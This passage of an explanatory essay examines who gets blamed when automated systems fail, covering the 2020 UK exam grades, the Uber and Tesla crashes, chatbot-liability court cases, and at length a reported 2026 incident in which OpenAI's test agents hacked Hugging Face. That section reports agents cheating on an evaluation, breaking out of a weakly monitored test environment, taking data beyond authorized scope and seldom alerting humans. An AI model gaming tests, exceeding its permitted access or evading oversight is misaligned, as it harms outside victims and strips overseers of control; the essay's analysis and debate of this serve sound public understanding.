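Ministers chose to cancel the exams. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chairman, told MPs that September that the regulator would have preferred socially distanced exams or a delay. After the cancellation, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, instructed Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to previous years'. Teachers' grades were much more generous than that, so any method that met this requirement had to mark down many pupils. Ofqual chose to use schools' past results to decide which pupils, so an outstanding pupil at a weak school was at greater risk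 than a similar pupil at a strong one.

Ofqual also chose to treat small classes differently, because its formula was unreliable for them. It used teachers' grades for classes of about five or fewer and gave them some weight in classes of up to about 15. This was statistically sensible, but private schools have more small classes. The share of entries with an A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives. Ofqual said it had found no general bias against poorer pupils. That can be true even if pupils in small classes had an advantage, because an average over all pupils can hide it.

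In the spring, the Royal Statistical Society had proposed two experts to advise Ofqual on its method, but the society objected to a confidentiality agreement that would have restricted what they could later say. The Office for Statistics Regulation reviewed the affair in 2021. It concluded that staff had acted with integrity, and that the public had lost confidence partly because of the belief that a statistical model could give every individual the right grade.

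The reversal came too late for some pupils. Universities had already given away their places, and some had to wait a year. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned the day before Johnson's speech. On the day of the speech, the government announced that the education department's most senior civil servant, Jonathan Slater, would leave. Williamson, the minister who had told officials what the algorithm should achieve, kept his post for another year. Blaming the algorithm may have helped him, but it did not protect the officials who had worked with it.

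### The Uber crash in Tempe

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, invited Uber to test its self-driving cars in the state after California stopped it from doing so in 2016. Ducey said Arizona welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads". But in March 2018 an Uber manager, Robbie Miller, emailed executives to warn that the test cars were routinely in accidents and that their operators lacked training.

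Five days later, on the night of 18 March, one of the cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake.

Officials publicly faulted Herzberg first. Within a day, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that Herzberg had come "from the shadows right into the roadway", that any driver would have struggled to avoid her and that Uber was probably not at fault. Three months later, police records showed that Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television talent show and that detectives had concluded an attentive driver could have stopped. Vasquez's lawyers later said she had only been listening to the show.

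The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in a November 2019 report. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. Uber's engineers had not programmed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crossing, so it classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement and could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

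The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, so that false alarms would not make the car stop abruptly, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

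The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators weakly and failing to deal with the boredom of watching a car that usually drives itself. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. The other contributing factors the NTSB listed were Herzberg's crossing where she did while affected by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by a company that had not put safety first.

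Eight months earlier, in March 2019, Sheila Polk, the county attorney handling the case, had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and had sent Vasquez's case back to the police for more work. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of probation.

Uber paid Herzberg's family an undisclosed settlement within two weeks, stopped testing in Arizona and sold its self-driving division in 2020. In surveys after the crash, people reported more fear of self-driving cars. But Vasquez was the only person convicted of a crime, which is why writers on the moral crumple zone cite the case so often. It is a less clear example than that of the Air France pilots, who were trying to save their aircraft. Vasquez had one main job and neglected it for much of the trip, though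 Uber's managers had designed a job that people are known to do badly and then removed the colleague who might have noticed.

### A Tesla drives into a house in Texas

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and hit a house at more than 70 miles per hour. The crash killed Martha Avila, 76, who was inside the house. The driver, Michael Butler, told police he had been using the car's driver assistance.

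Tesla had promoted the system for years under the name Full Self-Driving. Regulators and car experts complained that the name was misleading because drivers must watch the road throughout, and Tesla added the word "Supervised". At the time of the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was assuring the public that the feature was safe as the company prepared to make hundreds of thousands of cars fully automatic, according to the Associated Press report *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026).

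The car's automation came under suspicion almost at once. On 22 June, ABC News published *Tesla allegedly in autopilot mode crashes into house, woman killed* (Hemingway and Pereira, 2026), which repeated the sheriff's statement that Butler had been driving with an automated assistance system. Autopilot is an older and simpler Tesla product than the one in use that night. By the afternoon, ABC had changed the headline to *Tesla allegedly in driver-assist mode crashes into house, woman killed* (Hemingway and Pereira, 2026) and added an editor's note saying that the story had been "updated for clarity". Both headlines make the car the subject of "crashes", but both also include "allegedly", so ABC reported a suspicion rather than a fact.

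Tesla disputed the suspicion within days. Its head of self-driving said that Butler had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*. Prosecutors charged Butler with manslaughter on 1 July, the local news site Covering Katy reports.

The NTSB published its first findings on 15 July, and they supported Tesla's account. According to its *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), data from the car showed that Butler had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The speed limit was 30 miles per hour. The street ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right, and the car went straight on.

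Butler may therefore have been right that the system was on, but that did not mean it had caused the crash. Some reporting on the product remained confused even after the findings came out. *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, from the legal news service Law360, referred to the "so-called Autopilot feature".

Police near Houston had been too quick to suspect a Tesla's software once before. After a Tesla crashed and burned in April 2021, killing two men, local police believed nobody had been in the driver's seat, according to Claims Journal's *Automated Steering ‘Not Available’ on Texas Road Where Tesla Crashed* (2021). Security camera footage showed the owner getting into that seat. Investigators later examined the damaged steering wheel and the car's data recorder, and the NTSB concluded that somebody had been sitting there when the car crashed. In its final report,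 the NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's speed and intoxication.

People still had good reasons to suspect the software in Katy. The other federal agency involved, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, had opened 46 special investigations in a decade into crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance, more than a dozen of them fatal. Condon also describes a separate federal investigation of 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using the technology. Reporters were right to raise the software as a possible cause in June, but readers were wrong to treat it as established.

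The findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not determined the probable cause. When it opened the investigation, it said a final report would take 12 to 24 months, according to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*. Investigators may still explain why Butler pressed the pedal and what the software did while his foot was down. Avila's family has sued Butler and Tesla, according to ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026). An override does not automatically clear a manufacturer in court. In the 2025 Benavides case, a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible even though the driver had pressed the accelerator.

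### Which cases fit the swing

Only the exam grades clearly fit the swing from oracle to culprit. Johnson praised the formula's results and then, within a fortnight, blamed the formula, which had not changed. But he had an obvious political reason to change his description, so the case is weak evidence that he ever trusted the formula or later thought it had gone wrong by itself.

Horizon is close to the opposite. The Post Office treated the software as an oracle throughout the years it was failing, and sub-postmasters became the culprits because the company would not accept that the figures might be wrong. This fits the idea that people who overestimate a machine can only suspect the human, though that explains the behaviour of jurors and helpline staff better than that of managers who knew about the faults. The public noticed Horizon's critics only later, and the judge and the inquiry then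 mostly blamed people and companies, not the software.

The Tempe crash does not fit either. Blame moved from the victim to the operator. The NTSB described the software's errors in detail, but neither the police nor the prosecutors treated the machine as the wrongdoer.

In the Texas case, some people suspected the machine, but there is no sign that anyone went from trusting it to blaming it. Tesla defended its system before and after the crash, and the regulators investigating the system already had doubts beforehand, so the praise and the suspicion came from different people. The case also shows that blaming the machine is not always the braver or more accurate choice. If prosecutors are right about Butler, blaming the software would have excused the person most responsible.

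Access to data seems to have influenced the first account of a failure more than any general attitude to machines. When the data supported Tesla, it published its account within four days. Sub-postmasters waited years for Fujitsu's records, which did not support the Post Office. Two companies are too few to establish a rule. All four failures are also famous partly because people argued about who was to blame, so they cannot show how often each pattern occurs.

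| Case | Claims beforehand | First named | Main findings | Who bore the consequences | Fits the swing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, from 1999 | "Robust" accounts | Sub-postmasters | Software errors caused shortfalls; Post Office staff knew or should have known of faults | Sub-postmasters; taxpayers, through compensation | No: people took the blame while the software kept its authority |
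| Exam grades, 2020 | "Robust" and "dependable" results | The algorithm and ministers | The formula followed official choices about grade inflation, school history and class size | Pupils; two senior officials lost their posts | Yes, at least in what the prime minister said |
| Tempe crash, 2018 | Arizona's governor welcomed the test cars | The victim, then the operator | Operator not watching the road; Uber's poor safety management contributed | Herzberg and her family; the operator, through a conviction; Uber, through a settlement | No: blame fell mainly on people |
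| Texas crash, 2026 | Musk's assurances of safety | Driver assistance, alongside the driver | Driver overrode the system with the accelerator (preliminary) | Avila and her family; the driver faces a manslaughter charge; the lawsuit names him and Tesla | No: suspicion and praise came from different people |

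## The dispute over "rogue AI" after the Hugging Face breach of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an intruder had got into part of its systems. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that "an autonomous AI agent system" had driven the attack from end to end, though it did not know whose. Five days later OpenAI said that the intruders were its own models, whose hacking ability it had been testing. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They had taken credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories while trying to cheat on the test.

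Nearly everyone accepted that OpenAI's models had carried out the attack, but people disagreed about whether calling the models "rogue" explained the breach or excused OpenAI. After the earlier crashes in Tempe and Texas, people had argued over whether the machine or a human had caused the harm.

### The statement and the headlines

OpenAI (2026) did not use the word "rogue" in the statement it published on 21 July. The title, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", sounds like the announcement of a joint project. In the account of the attack, the models are the subject of most of the verbs. They "inferred" where the answers might be and went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". OpenAI's staff appear mostly as the people who discovered, investigated and repaired the damage. But OpenAI also disclosed that it had chosen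 to run the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, and to use versions of the models that were less likely to refuse.

Several newsrooms added the word "rogue" to OpenAI's account. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributes it to OpenAI, but quotes the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that "we had a significant security incident". A BBC headline, which Scott Alexander repeats at the start of his Astral Codex Ten post *The Hugging Face Incident*, also attributed "went rogue" to OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* added "blamed", which makes the company sound as if it were looking for an excuse. Other headlines were more dramatic, including one quoted in *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face* (Cluley, 2026): "Humanity is no longer in control of its most awesome creation".

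Reporters could use plainer wording. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) names the model as the cause without giving it a personality. Nobody seems to have counted how many outlets chose each kind of wording, and commentators tend to repeat the most striking headlines.

According to *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, from the American news site SAN, national media mostly adopted the framing of OpenAI's press release. That is fair for the emphasis on what the models did, but journalists added the word "rogue" themselves. Hugging Face had used the word "autonomous" before it knew who was responsible, so the emphasis on autonomy did not start with OpenAI. A company that has just been hacked also has a reason to call the intruder extraordinary, because a breach by an ordinary intruder would suggest that its defences had common weaknesses.

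### From "rogue" models to "civilizations"

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the breach and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The summary gives the models a more active role than the July statement did. It describes a "swarm" of agents that "respected the agent's tactical command" when one of them took charge, and it warns of "dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI also admits much more about itself in the summary, including that staff had noticed warning signs in May. This is hard to reconcile with the view that describing a machine as an agent must draw attention away from its maker.

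Later headlines showed no steady trend in either direction. Tangermann (2026), in *The Transcripts of OpenAI Models Plotting Together to Commit an Actual Crime*, portrayed the models as criminal conspirators. Fortune, in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), identified the agents as OpenAI's and promised to cover what the company had left out. By September, CBS News had made OpenAI part of the event's name in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*.

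The fiercest argument about wording began when a podcaster tried to explain the technical reports in plain English. In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, Patel (2026) wrote that "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" had arisen inside OpenAI, each from the remains of the last. The Verge's *The rise of AI 'civilizations' and the fall of corporate responsibility* objected that such words can shift responsibility from a company to the AI it built.

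Some facts fit Patel's metaphor. The agents shared files, divided work, invented rules for settling conflicts and left notes for successors. But the group that attacked Hugging Face was less than three days old when the attack began. The first "civilization" ended when OpenAI's security staff rebuilt a server, which cleared the agents' messages as a side effect.

"Secret" is the more misleading word. OpenAI's technical report describes an alert on 27 June that led security staff to the agents' improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test, a decision that readers who picture a hidden civilization will not expect. Patel wrote that humans were "more or less in the dark" about the scope of what was going on, though that seems true of OpenAI's leaders.

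Even so, Patel doesn't excuse the company, and calls AI training "kinda sloppy" in the essay. The earlier experiments on wording also give little reason to think that one noun would change many readers' judgements of OpenAI. Leaving out the June decision probably affects those judgements more.

### Advertising, misalignment or poor containment

In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, calls talk of rogue models a "convenient framing" that attributes intent to the models where none exists. She thinks it lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look "extremely powerful and unstoppable". In her view, the company simply neglected basic engineering.

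In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) writes that OpenAI's "apology doubles as an advertisement". The company described models too capable to contain rather than a badly built test, and it gave its victim access to the same technology for defence. Klonick, a law professor, fears that the hype will steer Congress towards the wrong laws. She borrows the technology historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts the industry's grandest claims, and so advertises AI's power while warning of its dangers.

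Criti-hype explains how one sentence can present an AI as both oracle and culprit. A company that says its model was so clever that it broke into another business is apologising for the model and praising it at once. The machine can be blamed without losing its authority, and in this case the offence was also evidence of its skill.

Parts of the July statement support Klonick. In it, OpenAI invited security teams to apply for access to its models and described the model mainly responsible as "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounds like a product about to go on sale. A week later, however, OpenAI added that this model was a research prototype it had never meant to release and that it had since cut off its own researchers' access to it, details that do little to advertise the model.

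Some people online claimed that OpenAI staged the breach, though Klonick does not. *A big week for AI denialism*, in the technology newsletter Platformer, calls the idea ridiculous because OpenAI lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and ended up in a police matter. It also doubts that any benefit from looking so capable could outweigh the risk of a model that OpenAI can't control and that might attack other companies. This is a better answer to people who suspect a stunt than to Klonick, since a company can be badly hurt by an accident and still describe it in the most flattering way available.

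Other commentators thought that denying the models had gone rogue was the real evasion. Oli Buckley, a British professor of cybersecurity, told Live Science that the models "didn't develop their own agenda". He said humans had set a test that rewarded success, had relaxed the controls and had underestimated what the models might do. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts almost all of this but objects to the comfort people may take from it. In *Going rogue*, he compares the breach to a well-known thought experiment in which somebody tells a powerful AI to make paperclips and it destroys the world to make more of them. The machine causes this catastrophe without ever acquiring a goal of its own.

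Alexander makes the same comparison in Astral Codex Ten. He first lists facts that make the breach less alarming, including that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking and that OpenAI may have botched the test environment. He then argues that saying "it was only doing what it was told" describes the problem without solving it. In his view, a system that pursues its assigned goal by means its makers never wanted is a textbook case of misalignment, the gap between what an AI system does and what its developers intend.

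Security specialists also disagreed about whether the system had gone rogue, partly because they defined the word differently. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey says the system had "not gone rogue", because it had a task and cheated to complete it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls it "definitely rogue" in the sense that it went far beyond what OpenAI intended. Alexander mentions a stricter definition from the writer Samuel Hammond, who reserves the term for an AI that has escaped its servers and is working to evade human control.

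Many specialists focused more on the test environment than on the models' character. Klonick quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the breach "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Stephen Casper, a public policy researcher at Harvard, told Scientific American that the models seemed neither well isolated nor well monitored. But Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, described such tests as "totally normal". Häggström adds that Anthropic soon disclosed three similar incidents of its own, the earliest from April. If several laboratories have had the same sort of accident, OpenAI's carelessness can't be the whole explanation, though the other laboratories could have been careless in the same way.

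### What the investigations found

OpenAI's own reports contain most of the evidence against the company. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, which they should not have been able to do. The test continued after the alert of 27 June. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and staff found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day agents were exchanging messages again. The company did not link its models to the attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted it to act sooner.

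The design of the test also contributed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded the models for cheating, which would have taught them to cheat more. In preliminary experiments, the models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers get, which makes it hard to attribute the tendency to the models alone.

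Klonick goes too far, though, when she concludes that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". The test environment had no direct internet access, and the agents had to get past several controls before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's controls were too weak to contain the models, and the company had already seen those controls fail.

The best evidence about the models' conduct comes from outside investigators. Staff from METR, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August and analysed about 1,300 records of agents at work. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had been told to use one specified approach and warned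 that others would fail.

METR found no agent that thought the attack was part of its task. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", meaning that Hugging Face was off limits. Another noted that its plan was outside the intended scope, but added that the task was impossible and wrote, "peers doing it. We should continue." In all the records, METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which an agent tried to do so.

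One agent, however, called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, saying it would manipulate a real person, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. The task therefore did not dictate what the agents did, and it is wrong to say that they merely followed orders.

These notes are better evidence than ChatGPT's "confession" to Jacob Irwin's mother, because the agents wrote them while deciding what to do. They show that the relevant rule appeared in the agents' reasoning but seldom changed what they did next. They don't prove that the agents understood right and wrong as a person would.

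The August findings also undermine the view Buckley and Häggström shared in July that the models never stopped pursuing the goal OpenAI had set. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. OpenAI wrote that some "stopped reasoning about what would help them complete their own task" and sought whatever might be useful to the group. Helping the group was not the main motive, however. METR used software to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. By that classification, 97 wanted information about the program that would score them or direct access to it, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

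News reports that the models had broken in to steal the answers were only partly right. Agents had already worked out how to produce answers that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted, so they gained nothing from the attack. But they wrongly expected the program to check how they had obtained the answers, and many attacked Hugging Face to find out how to fool it.

METR's evidence also has limits. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove confidential details from their report, though METR says the report discloses any removal important to its conclusions. There was so much text that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of it. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation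 of agents' behavior* said nobody should call the work independent and asked for the kind of access the NTSB has.

The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. Outsiders have therefore examined what the models did, while most of what the public knows about the company's mistakes comes from the company. As a result, the models' behaviour is the best documented part of the story, which may draw more attention to them than the word "rogue" does.

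### Does a more independent machine excuse its maker?

Khlaaf worries that talk of autonomy will allow OpenAI to "absolve" itself. Her worry makes sense only if people assume that a maker is less responsible for a machine the more it acts on its own. Platformer rejects that assumption, arguing that laboratories are responsible for their models even though they do not fully control them. The law has long dealt with harm done by beings that act for themselves, and it mostly supports Platformer.

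Employees make their own choices, but English and American law generally makes an employer pay for the wrongs they commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. A delivery firm is usually liable if its driver hits a cyclist while rushing to finish a round, and may be liable even if it had told the driver not to speed. It is usually not liable if the driver takes the van on a Sunday to rob a shop. The driver chose freely in both cases, but the firm's liability depends on how closely the act was connected with the job.

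By this comparison, OpenAI has a weaker defence if its models didn't go rogue than if they did. Agents that attacked Hugging Face to pass OpenAI's test resemble the speeding driver. Agents would resemble the robber only if they had abandoned the test for purposes of their own, and METR found that most had not.

The rules on dangerous animals are stricter still. The law holds keepers responsible because animals act on their own and can do great harm. Someone who keeps a tiger must normally pay if it escapes and mauls a neighbour, however strong the cage was. For a dog, liability traditionally depends on whether the keeper knew that this particular animal was dangerous, for instance because it had bitten before. OpenAI's agents had already broken out of their limits in May and June.

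Neither rule applies directly to software. An employer is liable for a wrong its employee commits, but an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot commit a wrong in law. The animal rules mainly cover injury and property damage, not stolen data. The comparisons are no basis for predicting how a court would treat OpenAI, but they show that a maker's responsibility need not shrink as its machine becomes more independent.

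The assumption is right in one kind of case. When a thief has taken a car whose owner left the keys inside and then run somebody over, courts have often, though not always, excused the owner, because a stranger's free choice came between the owner's carelessness and the injury. Talk of autonomy helps a company if it makes the model look like that thief. The word "civilization" encourages this comparison more than "our models" does, because it suggests a foreign power that happened to arise on OpenAI's computers. But OpenAI built and trained these agents, gave them the task and started them running, so they were hardly strangers to the company.

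The public may see this too, since Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a careless developer more than the AI that had chosen to hack a bank. But those participants had read about the developer's failure. Someone who saw only a headline in July 2026 knew that OpenAI's models had attacked another company, but not that OpenAI had turned off its filters. Nobody outside OpenAI yet knew about the alert in June.

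Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible. When OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said of OpenAI that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent." OpenAI's critics had mostly accused it of carelessness rather than malice.

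## When organisations blame the machine in court

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI admitted that its own models had done the damage. Other organisations have argued that when a system acts on its own, the act is not theirs. They start from the ordinary rule that a company is responsible for what it does and for what its people do on its behalf. They then argue that if nobody at the company wrote or approved a chatbot's false answer, the chatbot is responsible for it.

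The last step of the defence is weak because somebody at the company chose to put the chatbot in front of customers, and that choice is the company's act even if no employee saw the answer. A court that accepted the defence would also leave the customer with nobody to sue, because a chatbot is not a legal person.

### What companies tell the public

Crisis advisers usually ask whether the cause of a failure lay inside the company and whether the company could have controlled it. Prahl and Goh argued in *"Rogue Machines" and Crisis Communication* (2021) that both questions are harder to answer when AI fails. If a shop buys a chatbot from a vendor and loads it with its own price list, a wrong answer could come from the vendor's software, the price list or whatever the customer chose to type.

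Companies don't all respond to this uncertainty by blaming the machine. When Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon faced much the same criticism of their facial recognition products at about the same time, their reactions ranged from accommodating to defensive. In many controversies, companies can't blame the machine. Researchers at Oxford's Saïd Business School collected 106 disputes over AI and found that half concerned privacy intrusions, where people had usually decided what data to collect and how to use it.

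It is uncertain whether customers accept this excuse. *When Algorithms Fail* (2021) draws on research into mind perception to predict that consumers react less negatively to a brand after an algorithm's error than after a person's. But people can also hold a firm responsible when its robots or chatbots fail. *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* (De Freitas, 2025) reports that people tend to blame the AI first, but blame the company more if it overstated what the AI could do. A company that sells its system as an oracle may therefore find it harder to blame the system for a failure.

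Managers may not want to use the excuse either. Poznań University of Economics and Business' *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability in an industry* describes a study by Gaczek and Leszczyński in which managers felt more responsible for an ethically questionable marketing decision when AI played a part in it. The finding is about how managers feel, and a company's lawyers may still blame the AI.

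Some companies use the opposite defence and say that humans made the decision. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a lawsuit by the families of deceased patients against the American insurer UnitedHealth. The families say an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved, and that UnitedHealth knew 90% of the algorithm's denials were wrong but expected fewer than 1% of patients to appeal. UnitedHealth answers that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. If that is true, the company is still responsible for its reviewers. The defence helps mainly because it attributes the denials to thousands of separate human judgements, which are harder to challenge together than one faulty program.

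### Air Canada's chatbot

The most famous case of an organisation blaming its machine was a dispute over a few hundred dollars between Air Canada and a passenger, Jake Moffatt. After Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on which the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund, though an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

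British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". He wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission".

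People often retell this as if Air Canada had used those words, as the security technologist Bruce Schneier does in *AI and Liability* (2026). The phrase was Rivers's interpretation of an argument that the airline never explained. The actual argument was odder, since it would also have freed Air Canada from responsibility for what its human staff told customers. An employee presented the airline's case, and part of its response was boilerplate, so the dispute is poor evidence that large companies have a considered strategy of blaming their chatbots.

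Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it made an untrue or misleading statement, that it did so carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that relying on it cost Moffatt money. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all five. He wrote that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

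He awarded the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost, which he calculated as C$650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. (Two slips in his addition cost Moffatt another C$20.)

### A clinic that could not control its chatbot

Aesthetify, a German cosmetic clinic run by two doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, took the argument much further. In April 2025 somebody asked the chatbot on its website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes and offered an appointment. Neither doctor had that qualification, and when asked again, the chatbot gave them two specialist titles that do not exist.

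Aesthetify told the Higher Regional Court of Hamm that the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities, so its answers involved no human decision. Nobody could establish whether the question, faulty training data or missing safeguards had caused the mistake. An outside firm had built the chatbot, and the clinic's own texts contained no such error.

The judges rejected all of this on 12 May 2026, in a judgment published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW. They described the chatbot as a technical means of communicating with patients and found that the company had enough control over it. The strongest evidence they cited was that Aesthetify, after receiving a warning letter, had the chatbot reprogrammed to answer neutrally and added a filter for the German word for "specialist", and the false answers then stopped.

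The clinic argued that a mistake is always easier to prevent once somebody has pointed it out, and that a chatbot can make countless others. The judges answered that people considering cosmetic treatment obviously ask about a doctor's qualifications, so the clinic should have tested that question before launch. They did not decide what would happen if a user had provoked a false answer with a leading question.

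Aesthetify also argued that consumers knew chatbots made mistakes. The judges disagreed. They thought people regard machines as less error-prone than humans, and added that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot its customers distrusted. They cited no research for their first point, and surveys of trust in chatbots show more mixed results. Their second point is stronger, because a company that benefits from customers' trust in its system cannot easily complain that they should have been suspicious.

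### Google and the user who should have checked

Google argued in court in Munich that the words in its AI Overview were other people's. AI Overviews answer a search with a paragraph or more of generated text above the usual links. When users searched for a Munich publisher together with the word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and invented phone calls. The software had confused the publisher and its subsidiary with dubious firms unconnected to them.

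On 28 May 2026 the Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) temporarily barred Google from repeating most of the claims. Google had argued that it was only displaying information from other websites, which would have made it liable only after it learned of an obvious violation. The judges replied that the overview evaluated the material in its own words, gave readers advice and made connections that none of the linked pages made. They treated the text as Google's own statement because only Google could influence the system and its algorithms.

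Google's lawyers argued at the hearing that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper headline that makes sense on its own. A publisher is liable for such a headline even if the article corrects it, because many people read no further. The overview gave no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The judges also noted that a summary would be much less useful if everyone had to verify it.

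Checking the linked sources might not have helped much. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites a test by the start-up Oumi in which 91% of the overviews were correct, but the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct ones.

The judges based their ruling partly on the lack of a warning, so a prominent one might make a difference in another case. They also said that a duty to check an overview might arise only after a complaint, and the publishers had complained in February. The order forbids statements and awards no compensation. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google planned to appeal and says its overviews "reflect the information that exists on the web".

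Four days later, a Berlin court ruled differently when a perfume company objected to overviews that named its brands beside cheaper imitations. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* reports that the judges thought users would recognise the text as a summary of other websites, over which Google had no "decisive influence".

*KI Flash* (2026), from the law firm SKW Schwarz, suggests the decisions may be compatible, because the Berlin overview stayed close to its sources and the question in trademark law is whether Google was using the brands in its own advertising. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), from the law firm Grünecker, prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every answer as the provider's own could lead providers to remove too much. That worry is reasonable for accurate summaries, but much less persuasive when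 the software has invented an accusation, because the linked websites never made it and the victim can't sue them.

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees German courts converging on holding companies liable for what their systems say. He cites Hamm, Munich and two 2025 decisions from Frankfurt and Hamburg, but leaves out Berlin. The Munich and Berlin courts do agree on a narrower point, since neither treated the AI as the speaker. The Munich judges attributed the words to Google, and the Berlin judges attributed them to other websites.

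### How Workday can be an agent when its software is not

The most important test of a vendor's responsibility in the United States is Derek Mobley's discrimination lawsuit against Workday, which supplies software for screening job applicants. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs at employers that used the software, and all of them turned him down. Workday replied that it only supplied the software and that its customers decided whom to hire.

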